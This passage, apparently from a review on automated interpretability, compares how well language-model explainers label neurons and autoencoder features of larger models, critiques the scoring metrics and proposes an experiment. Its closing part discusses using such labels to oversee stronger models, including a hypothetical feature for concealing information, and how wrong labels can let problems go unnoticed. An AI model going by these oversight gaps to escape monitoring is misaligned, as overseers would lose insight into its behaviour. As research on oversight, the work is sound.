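Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject while keeping GPT-4 as the explainer. According to Atkinson and Feucht's summary, explanation scores "plummet" as the subject grows. GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest released model at the time, so the subjects were almost certainly weaker and probably had few concepts that GPT-4 lacked. The drop in scores therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was too weak to explain the larger subjects.

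A larger subject model has more neurons, so explaining all of them takes more compute, but the average score falls only if the additional neurons are harder to explain.

OpenAI suggested that larger models are harder to explain because they have more late layers, which may be harder to explain. This could lower the average score even if size had no other effect. Suppose neurons in the first layer score 0.30 in every model, and the score falls by 0.005 with each further layer. A 12-layer model would then average 0.27 and a 48-layer model 0.18, even though the tenth layer would score the same in both.

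Scores fell with depth in the original experiments, but later studies found that deeper layers are not always harder to explain. Puri and colleagues described neurons in four layers of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Clarity was 0.60 in layer 3, 0.44 in layer 12, 0.67 in layer 20 and 0.59 in layer 25. Layer 20 had an advantage because the researchers had tuned their method on it. When they inspected 50 neurons from layer 12 by hand, they found that many responded to several unrelated things. For autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found the lowest scores in the earliest layers and roughly constant scores after that.

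Tangled neurons are a better-supported cause. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could explain well. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, and had the simulator predict its activations from the explanation. They then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better with those predictions, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The subject model, layer and explainer were the same, so the layer contained things GPT-4 could describe that didn't line up with single neurons. But the search selects for directions that are easy to describe, so it can't measure how much of the layer they account for.

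It is less clear that neurons become more tangled as models grow. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons, to detect more than 100 known features. On average, the larger models represented these features with fewer neurons. As models grew, some features gained their own neuron, others split into finer features, and others hardly changed. This seems to conflict with the falling explanation scores, but the probes covered only features the researchers thought to look for. A larger model could represent those more cleanly while its other neurons became harder to describe.

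The decline is much smaller in recent results with a stronger explainer. In Han and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's one-shot explanations of autoencoder features had an average simulation score of 0.67 for the 2B subject model and 0.60 for the 20B one. With 40 features per model, this difference could be chance. The share of written test sentences that activated the feature also had no clear trend with model size. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* had people judge explanations of nine image models and found no gain in interpretability from scale.

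### Whether autoencoder features solve the problem

If tangled neurons caused most of the decline, explaining autoencoder features instead should remove much of it. Paulo and colleagues compared neurons with features, using the same 4-bit Llama 70B to explain and score both. To make the neurons sparser, they counted only the 32 most active ones on each token.

| What the explainer described | Fuzzing | Detection |
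|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 16,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 131,000 features, Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Neurons, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 262,000 features, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Features of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Llama's neurons scored no better than the features of an autoencoder with random weights, while its trained features scored higher than Gemma's.

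Features of a much smaller model score almost the same as those of Gemma 2 9B. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), whose examples come from Llama 3.2 1B, reports medians of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection with Paulo and colleagues' method. The studies used different autoencoders and texts, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign of a steep decline in scores between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

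Puri and colleagues' results are less favorable to autoencoders. In Gemma 2 2B, features had higher responsiveness than neurons (0.78 versus 0.74) and higher purity (0.69 versus 0.61), but lower clarity (0.57 versus 0.67). Many feature descriptions were nearly right but too imprecise for a model to write texts that activated the features. Autoencoders seem to separate concepts, but some of the resulting concepts are harder to describe.

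The two studies' results also differ for larger autoencoders. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, scores rose with the number of features, as the table shows. In Puri and colleagues' tests, all four measures fell when the number of features increased from 16,000 to 65,000, including responsiveness (from 0.78 to 0.71) and purity (from 0.69 to 0.66). The same happened with Neuronpedia's labels, whose clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29.

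Much of the disagreement probably comes from the inactive texts. Suppose a small autoencoder has a feature for fruit, a larger one has a feature for watermelons, and the explainer describes both as "fruit". If the inactive texts are random and 4% of them mention fruit, a detection scorer accepts every text about watermelons and wrongly accepts that 4%, which gives the watermelon feature's description a balanced accuracy of 0.98. If the inactive texts were all about other fruit, the scorer would accept everything and the description would score 0.5. A model asked to write about fruit would rarely mention watermelons, so the description would have low clarity.

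Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, warning that random inactive texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word in general or only in a certain context, and that the problem gets worse as features become more specific. They also cite two studies in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a feature from others with similar directions.

The selection of features may also favor larger autoencoders. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the features in the 131,000-feature autoencoders fired 200 times or fewer, compared with about 10% in the 16,000-feature ones. A feature needs 40 activating texts for the explainer and 100 more for the scorer, so many of the rarest features can't be tested. Responsiveness is also measured on existing texts, and it still fell in Puri and colleagues' study, so the need to write new texts can't be the only difference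 between the studies. Puri and colleagues' explainer saw only the strongest activations, while Paulo and colleagues' saw examples from the whole range.

Sometimes the feature is at fault rather than the description. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this without descriptions. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 texts that activate a feature of Gemma 2 2B and asked for ten similar ones. Sensitivity, the share of the new texts that activate the feature, averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million.

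People compared 62 of the texts that failed to activate the feature with real activating examples, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it. So a description can be right about everything a reader could notice and still fail to predict when the feature fires.

This puts a ceiling on clarity. If texts that fit a perfect description activate the feature with probability q, and ordinary texts almost never do, then counting ties as half gives

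P = q + (1 − q)/2, so clarity = |2P − 1| = q

The ceiling would fall from about 0.93 to 0.86 between 65,000 and a million features. Puri and colleagues found a drop of 0.11 with a much smaller increase in size, so low sensitivity probably explains only part of it. Tian and colleagues had to leave out 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, because the features fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpt was shortened, and these could be less sensitive than the ones they tested.

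The explainer's wording also contributes. When Tian and colleagues added automated descriptions to the prompt in early tests, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to overly general descriptions.

### Concepts the explainer can't recognize

None of these results settles what happens when the subject can do things the explainer can't. To predict from the text when a feature fires, a reader has to approximate the computation behind it. Paulo and colleagues point out that this may be hard when a highly capable subject is working on a difficult task. The explainer may be too weak to find the right explanation, or the scorer too weak to apply it.

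Suppose a feature fires in records of chess games when one side can force a win. A small explainer that can't judge chess positions sees 40 excerpts and answers "chess". If the detection test compares these excerpts with random texts, one in a thousand of which is about chess, this answer gets a balanced accuracy of 0.9995. If it compares them with chess positions where neither side can force a win, the answer gets 0.5. The usual test, which uses random texts, would therefore give a nearly perfect score to an explanation that leaves out the forced win.

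Average scores are unlikely to reveal the problem either. If the explainer could not explain 2% of a large model's features, and the fuzzing scores for those features fell from 0.76 to the chance level of 0.51, the average would fall by only 0.005.

But the explainer's task is easier than the subject's in some ways. The subject has to detect the forced win from the moves so far, while the explainer can also read what comes after. In Paulo and colleagues' excerpts, the active token can be any of the 32 tokens, so a later comment such as "mate in three" could reveal the pattern to an explainer that can't play chess. The explainer also sees many examples at once and only has to find what they have in common.

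A larger subject model has more features, but they aren't necessarily all harder to explain. Most might still be about things like apostrophes, legal terms or watermelons. In that case, an explainer above some level of ability could describe most features of a subject of any size. The features it missed would mostly be tied to abilities that the large model has and the small one lacks, which matter most for safety.

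Explainers of every size may fail to explain some features. OpenAI raises the possibility that a neuron represents a single concept that people don't understand or have words for. A larger explainer might recognize such a concept, but it would still have to express it in a short phrase that readers could use.

### Describing what a feature does to the output

To address the problem, Paulo and colleagues describe some features by their effects. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple pattern, and its explanation got a detection score of only 0.6. An explainer working from the feature's inputs would have to recognize contexts in which a word about reputation is likely to come next, while one working from its effects only has to read a list of words that become more likely.

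Effects can also distinguish features that activate on the same inputs. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. "Periods" accurately describes its inputs whether it prepares the model to capitalize the next word or counts sentences.

There is some evidence that the two approaches cover different features. The effects of features with low fuzzing scores tended to be slightly easier to explain, but the relationship was weak, and the effects of features in early layers were generally hard to explain.

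An explainer may be unnecessary for describing some of a feature's effects. One of Puri and colleagues' baselines uses the model's weights to list the tokens that a feature promotes most directly. These lists scored higher on faithfulness than a prompted explainer's descriptions (0.29 compared with 0.21) but lower on clarity (0.38 compared with 0.57). They describe a feature's effects better than they describe what activates it.

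This approach works best when a feature has a quick and visible effect. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer the changes in next-token probabilities, and in their test the subject model generated at most eight tokens. A feature that helps a model carry out a plan over thousands of tokens might hardly change the next word. It might also make ordinary words like "first" or "then" more likely. A small explainer could easily describe that pattern, but the description would reveal nothing about the plan.

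### Who labels the largest models now

AI companies have trained autoencoders on models much larger than those in most explainer studies. Paulo and colleagues cite work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and report that the Anthropic researchers explained Sonnet's features with a method similar to that of Bills and colleagues. Neither company has disclosed its model's size.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Users can browse features of the 27B chat model on Neuronpedia, where Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* demonstration (2025) focuses on safety-relevant ones. *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) covers seven open models, the largest three with 27, 30 and 35 billion parameters. Qwen's 27B model has 64 layers and about 80,000 features per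 layer, so each complete set has more than 5 million features.

People still usually label so many features by showing their activating texts to what *Qwen-Scope* calls "a stronger language model", but the labeler may not be stronger than the model it explains. Puri and colleagues list Neuronpedia among the users of GPT-4o mini, a low-cost model of undisclosed size. Some features on the site may therefore already come from models larger than the one that labeled them, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the size ratio.

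Public labels score poorly. Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 2B with their own descriptions and the simple word-counting baseline.

| Descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Word lists | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The labels did about as well on clarity as lists of common words. Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 3 also did badly when Meng and colleagues checked them by hand. A better prompt raised every measure in the table, so the labels' faults can't be due only to the size of the explained model.

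Some researchers avoid needing a complete catalogue by searching only for features related to a particular behavior. When a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt, the Qwen Team ranked the features by how strongly they fired on that answer, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, which fixed the problem. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded which features fired during a sample refusal to look for those that make Qwen3 models refuse requests. This approach needs far fewer labels, or none, but it only finds features for behavior that someone already knows to look for.

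### The missing experiment

The direct way to find out whether small explainers can handle large subjects is to test several sizes of each. *Gemma Scope 2* provides most of the materials. It covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, and its autoencoders have matching sizes and relative depths across the models. The four larger models could also serve as explainers, along with a model from another family in case Gemma models are better at explaining each other. Among the Gemma models, subjects would range from 0.01 to 27 times the size of their explainers.

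A falling score at high ratios would not be enough to show that the ratio matters. Large subjects might be harder for every explainer, and small explainers might be worse on every subject. Both effects would lower the score as the ratio rises. The important question is whether a small explainer loses more ground on a large subject than on a small one. If G is the large explainer's average score minus the small explainer's on the same features, the quantity to measure is

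D = G(large subject) − G(small subject)

For example, suppose the 27B and 1B explainers score 0.76 and 0.70 on a small subject. If they score 0.70 and 0.64 on a large one, D is 0, and the existing comparisons between explainers would also hold for larger subjects. If they score 0.70 and 0.58, D is 0.06, and those comparisons would understate the small explainer's disadvantage on larger subjects.

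Measuring D precisely takes many features. If the gap between the explainers varies from feature to feature with a standard deviation of σ, and the test covers n features in each subject, the standard error is

SE(D) = √(2σ²/n)

If σ is 0.10, which is only a guess, the standard error is 0.014 for 100 features and 0.006 for 500. A D of 0.03 would then be barely distinguishable from chance with 100 features, but clearly distinguishable with 500. Testing more features is probably a better use of effort than testing each one more thoroughly. In a pilot with 80 neurons from an image model, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that adding neurons moved the average toward its full-sample value faster than adding images and judgments per neuron did.

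Everything else should stay fixed, since van der Ben and colleagues found that choices such as prompt wording, the sample of texts and the type of autoencoder account for most of the variation in scores. The same strong model should score every explainer's explanations, and software should force every explainer's output into a valid format. The experiment should also include autoencoders of several sizes, because a 16,000-feature autoencoder might divide a 27B model's concepts more coarsely than a 1B model's, which could make the larger subject look easier to explain.

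Test texts could be chosen as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which tests each feature on up to 50 texts that activate it, 50 random texts that don't, and up to 50 that don't but do activate a feature with a similar direction. The explanations and tests use separate articles, and each excerpt ends at the token in question so that later text can't reveal the answer. In the study, two models with 32 and 24 billion parameters also tested each other's descriptions, which prevents a model from favoring its own wording.

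The correct explanations for a real model's features are unknown, so the experiment also needs artificial features with known explanations. Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier test of this kind, for a method called SASC. Its developers built artificial modules that respond to text close in meaning to a known phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered the right explanation for 88% of them, and for about 67% when the researchers added noise or restricted the texts. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that even the lower figure is too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases.

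The artificial features in this experiment should become gradually harder to recognize. A program could mark texts that contain a date, then texts with an arithmetic mistake, then chess positions with a forced win. An explainer would receive the marked texts in the same format as texts on which a real feature had fired. This part doesn't need a large subject, so it could show with little compute which concepts an 8B explainer fails to recognize. The real features would then show how often such concepts occur in larger subjects.

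Scoring would cost only about $110 at the 2024 prices Paulo and colleagues used for detection with Llama 70B. Five explainers would each explain 500 features in each of five subjects, giving 12,500 explanations to test on 150 texts each. Running the subjects on enough text to find the examples would cost more, but the largest subject takes up only 54 gigabytes at 16 bits.

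## Why a good score may not mean a reliable explanation

The usual detection test gives the scorer equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate a feature, but most features are rarely active in ordinary text. Paulo and colleagues put the active share at under 0.01% of contexts. At that rate, an explanation can do well on the test and still be wrong most of the times it predicts activation in ordinary text.

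### Balanced tests and rare features

Suppose a scorer using an explanation correctly flags 75% of active texts and wrongly flags 25% of inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75, close to the median for Llama 3.1 70B's explanations. In a test with 100 texts of each kind, it flags 75 active texts and 25 inactive ones, so three quarters of its flags are correct.

Now give the scorer a million ordinary texts, 100 of which activate the feature. It flags 75 of the 100, along with 249,975 of the others, so only about 0.03% of the flagged texts are true cases. With π for the share of all texts that activate the feature, t for the share of active texts the scorer flags and f for the share of inactive texts it flags,

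share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be correct here, the false alarm rate f would have to fall to about 0.0075%, or one in 13,000 inactive texts. A test with 100 inactive texts can't measure a rate that low. Even if the scorer rejects all 100, f could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence), in which case only one flag in 400 would be correct. Ruling out rates above 0.0075% would take about 40,000 inactive texts with no false alarms.

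A researcher who can run the subject model can see where a feature fires without an explanation. But a label that is too broad can mislead them about what the feature's activity means. If a feature labeled "threats" doesn't fire, the researcher may conclude that the text contains no threats, when the feature fires on only one narrow kind.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 metrics give a lower score when a label is too broad, as a useful metric should. They simulated such a label by taking the texts that fit a neuron's correct concept and adding an equal number of random texts. For a feature that fires on one text in 10,000, this halves the share of the label's texts that activate the feature, but balanced accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.99995.

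On real neurons, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 in only 54% of cases, and AUC in 59%. Correlation fell in 99.9% of cases when computed on all the texts, but in only 60% when half the sample came from the texts that activated the neuron most strongly. The simulation score's formula is therefore sound, but the usual choice of test texts makes it lenient. Tests such as clarity, in which a model writes new texts from an explanation, have the opposite bias. They favor explanations that are too narrow, because the new texts never include the cases an explanation leaves out.

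A label can also be accurate without singling out its feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined human-written labels for 722 features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. About 82% of the features shared their exact label with at least one other, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". Some of this overlap is harmless, since two models can each have a feature for plural nouns. But the annotators' notes show that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra and others in scientific writing, a difference the label leaves out.

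McCann proposes testing each explanation on texts that activate either its feature or a similar one, but not both. An explanation that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection.

### Why averages reveal little about rare features

A good average score doesn't help much if only a few features matter. Suppose one feature in 1,000 is important for safety. A random sample of 500 features has only a 39% chance of including at least one, so the average score would be almost the same whether the explanations of safety-relevant features were excellent or useless.

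An average score can also be stable when the scores of individual features are not. Van der Ben and colleagues scored features of Pythia-160M on four collections of text, and the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But stable differences between features accounted for only 15% of the variation in individual scores. Scores may vary partly because some features are easier to explain in one kind of text, such as computer code, but that can't be the only reason, because scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

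Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning changed its detection score little but its fuzzing score a lot. Stable differences between features accounted for 82% to 93% of the variation in detection scores, but only 24% to 27% in fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, at a correlation of 0.69. That is hard to reconcile with these figures, because a score with only 27% stable variation should have a correlation of at most about 0.52 with anything else. The two versions of fuzzing probably differ in reliability, so anyone who uses fuzzing should measure how stable their own version is.

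### Error rates of the best neuron explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. The sample came from the top 0.6% of explanations, those with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the explanation. They then computed two error measures:

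- Precision is the share of fitting phrases on which the neuron fired. It averaged 0.64.
- Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the explanation. It averaged 0.50.

The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. One neuron, explained as "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on 1959 in one sentence but not on 2003 in another.

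A precision of 0.64, or 64%, is far better than the 0.03% in the earlier example. But the test used the best explanations available and phrases that did fit them, so a scorer's mistakes on unrelated text didn't count. Huang and colleagues' standard was also strict in one way, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, although GPT-4 had written the explanations from the strongest activations.

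Among these 300 explanations, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and even a good measure might rank explanations poorly within such a narrow range. Still, the result shows that a score above 0.8 doesn't guarantee accuracy, and that choosing the highest scores within that range doesn't help find more accurate explanations.

Huang and colleagues explain how an inaccurate explanation can score so well. The original test used five of the neuron's strongest texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If a share n of all texts do, the chance is

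1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

When one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time.

### High scores for untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good scores show that a model has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A 4-bit Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored explanations for 100 features per autoencoder.

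Among the smallest models, the random versions had lower fuzzing scores than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for Pythia-6.9B the scores overlapped. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and scores fell almost to chance.

This control suggests why random models score so well. A network with random weights still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, and the autoencoder can learn to detect that vector. One feature of an untrained Pythia-6.9B fires on "papers" and another on "trainers". The explanation that mentions the word "papers" is correct and deserves its high score, but the feature reflects the word, not something the model learned.

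Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. With pᵢ for the share of its total activation that falls on token i, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring explanations, as a feature for an abstract concept should.

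The researchers claim that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found what trained models have learned. They don't conclude that autoencoders fail to find it. In earlier tests, Bricken and colleagues did find a clear difference in scores between trained and random one-layer transformers, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in language already correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

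In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested partly random autoencoders on trained models. In some, they fixed either the directions that represent the features or the weights that determine when features fire. In others, they let each direction move only a limited distance from its random start. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

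Paulo and colleagues' random autoencoder did much worse, but it was a different control. The scores below come from different tests, so only scores in the same row can be meaningfully compared.

| Study | Subject model | Autoencoder | Control's score | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | Random | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Heap and colleagues | Random | Trained | About the same as normal (6.9B) | – |
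| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Partly random | 0.87 | 0.90 |

An untrained autoencoder's features are random mixtures of whatever the subject represents, so they rarely follow a pattern that an explanation could describe. Their low scores show that fuzzing can distinguish features that lack a clear pattern. But a feature can have a clear pattern even when the subject has learned nothing, as Heap and colleagues' results show.

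Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders were only partly random. In some, training could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions. In others, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoders still learned when each feature should fire, which is what an explanation describes.

### What a feature does to the output

An explanation can predict correctly when a feature fires without revealing what it does. Bills and colleagues considered a test that replaces a neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the subject's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula. With D for the average change in the next-token probabilities,

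ablation score = 1 − D(predicted activations) / D(average activation)

The ablation score is 1 if replacing the neuron's activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions work no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation instead because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy. Even the ablation score only tests whether the predicted activations are good enough to keep the model working, not whether a reader could work out the neuron's effect from its explanation.

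Huang and colleagues tested the effects more directly by swapping activations between prompts. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The year after 2000 is" and copied one neuron's activation into a second run, on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They also did this with groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations.

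On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanation scores had about the same effect as random ones. Neurons chosen by score for numbers did better than random, but much worse than neurons the researchers chose by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words. In the first layer, the 20% that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues never found a single neuron that changed the model's answer by itself, so even a perfect explanation of one neuron would have failed the strictest version of this test. Some groups of neurons were influential, but explanation scores were a poor way to find them.

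Paulo and colleagues' intervention score rates explanations written from a feature's effects. They amplify the feature while the subject continues a prompt, and a scorer then estimates how probable the explanation is, given the resulting text:

S = average of [ln p(explanation | amplified text) − ln p(explanation | ordinary text)]

If amplifying a feature raises the probability of the explanation "reputation" from 1% to 5%, S is ln 5, or about 1.6. A very strong intervention is easy to explain because the model may write only words about reputation. The researchers therefore compare features only at the same strength, measured by how far the intervention shifts the next-token probabilities. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than random directions.

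Intervention and fuzzing scores had a slight negative correlation, but the two scores were for different explanations of each feature, one written from the feature's effects and the other from the texts that activate it. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether an explanation written from texts also predicts effects.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same descriptions on both inputs and outputs. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the sentences that should activate it. For the output test, Gemini saw three sets of texts, one generated with the feature amplified and two with random features amplified, and had to pick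 the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

GPT-4o mini wrote most of the descriptions, using three sources of information. The first was the usual activating texts. The second was a vocabulary projection, which multiplies the feature's direction v by the subject's output matrix W to find the tokens it promotes most directly:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

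The third was the list of tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test.

| Source of the description | Gemma 2 2B features: input | Gemma 2 2B features: output | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons: input | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
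| Transluce's database | – | – | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token changes | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

The descriptions in Transluce's database, which were selected for their high simulation scores, did best on the input test. On the output test they were right only 39% of the time, barely above chance. An explanation can therefore score very well on inputs and still give a reader almost no information about the neuron's effect. However, no method did well on the output test for these neurons, so their effects may just be hard to describe.

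Descriptions from activating texts sometimes predict a feature's effects fairly well. For autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, these descriptions passed the output test 71.8% of the time, about as often as descriptions from token changes and more often than those from vocabulary projections. Descriptions of a feature's inputs and of its effects can also complement each other. For example, one feature fires on phrases about bidding and competition and promotes the word "war", as in "bidding war".

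Output-based descriptions can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens linked to each feature. These prompts activated about 62% of the features in the model's main stream of activations and 9% of those in its MLP layers. Features that seem dead in one collection of text may therefore be active in another, and a test on the first collection would leave them out.

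In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) read features' effects from the weights without using an explainer. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models promoted a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". Liu and Deng then switched off a sample of such features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In 88% to 100% of cases, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent group. The one-quarter figure depends on hand-chosen cutoffs, but it suggests many features have no simple effect on the next word.

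### When the same model explains and scores

In Paulo and colleagues' intervention experiment, Llama 3.1 8B both wrote the explanations and scored them. This saves compute, but the model's scores may not reflect mistakes in its own explanations. A weak simulator's random errors lower scores, but if the explainer and scorer make the same mistake, the score can be too high.

Suppose a small model both explains and scores a feature that fires on Catalan text, but can't tell Catalan from Spanish. It explains the feature as "Spanish text", then accepts all the Catalan examples because it takes them for Spanish. If 1% of the random inactive texts are in Spanish, it also wrongly accepts those, which gives the explanation a balanced accuracy of 0.995. A scorer that knows both languages would still accept the Spanish texts but reject every Catalan example, and the score would fall to 0.495.

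| Explanation | Small model scores it | Capable model scores it |
|---|---|---|
| "Spanish text" (wrong) | 0.995 | 0.495 |
| "Catalan text" (right) | 0.995 | 1.00 |

The small model gives both explanations the same score, and testing more random texts wouldn't change that. Adding Spanish texts as difficult inactive examples would lower both scores but still wouldn't show which explanation is right.

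The simplest check is to rescore the explanations with a capable model from another family. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 70B gave similar fuzzing and detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, so shared misunderstandings don't seem to raise Llama 70B's average much. An 8B model probably has more gaps in its knowledge. Even at 70B, the average could hide large errors on a few features.

A scorer from another family may also share some of the first model's gaps, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A program can instead score explanations of features about particular words or spellings, though not of a feature about sarcasm. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) informally tested this approach by having language models turn feature descriptions into text patterns that a program can search for, then measuring precision and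 recall. It describes low precision as a systematic problem in automated explanations.

Artificial features with a known meaning are a stronger test because the right answer doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Researchers could also use them to compare the small model's score for its own explanation with an independent model's score. The difference would show how much the small model scores its own explanations too highly, and for which concepts.

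Some neurons have known meanings. For example, each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons like these to test how well each metric ranks correct explanations above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. Ordinary correlation scored 0.88, but this fell to 0.66 when half the sample came from the texts that activated the neuron most strongly.

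Researchers can also plant features earlier in the process, to check whether an autoencoder finds them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, so a model would have had no chance to explain or score most of the rare ones.

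## What small explainers can contribute to the oversight of stronger models

Weak-to-strong oversight means supervising a more capable model with a less capable one. In most research on it, the weaker model judges what the stronger one writes or does, such as an answer or a piece of code. A small explainer instead describes what the features inside the stronger model respond to, and someone else uses those descriptions to look for problems.

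A small explainer can help oversee a stronger model without judging its outputs, which can take almost as much skill as producing them because a clever mistake looks like good work. For example, if a feature labeled "concealing information" fires while the model writes a harmless-looking answer, the overseer has a reason to look closer even without finding anything wrong in the answer. But the label only describes the feature, so someone still has to work out what the feature's activity means for the model's behavior. A wrong label is also harder to notice than bad code because it doesn't cause a crash, so it can stay in a catalogue indefinitely.

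### Learning from a weak supervisor

People may one day have to supervise models much smarter than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by putting a small model in the people's place. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes, and its accuracy is the weak performance.
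2. Fine-tune a large model on those flawed labels. Its accuracy against the correct answers is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The result is the share of the gap between the small model and the ceiling that the large model closes:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

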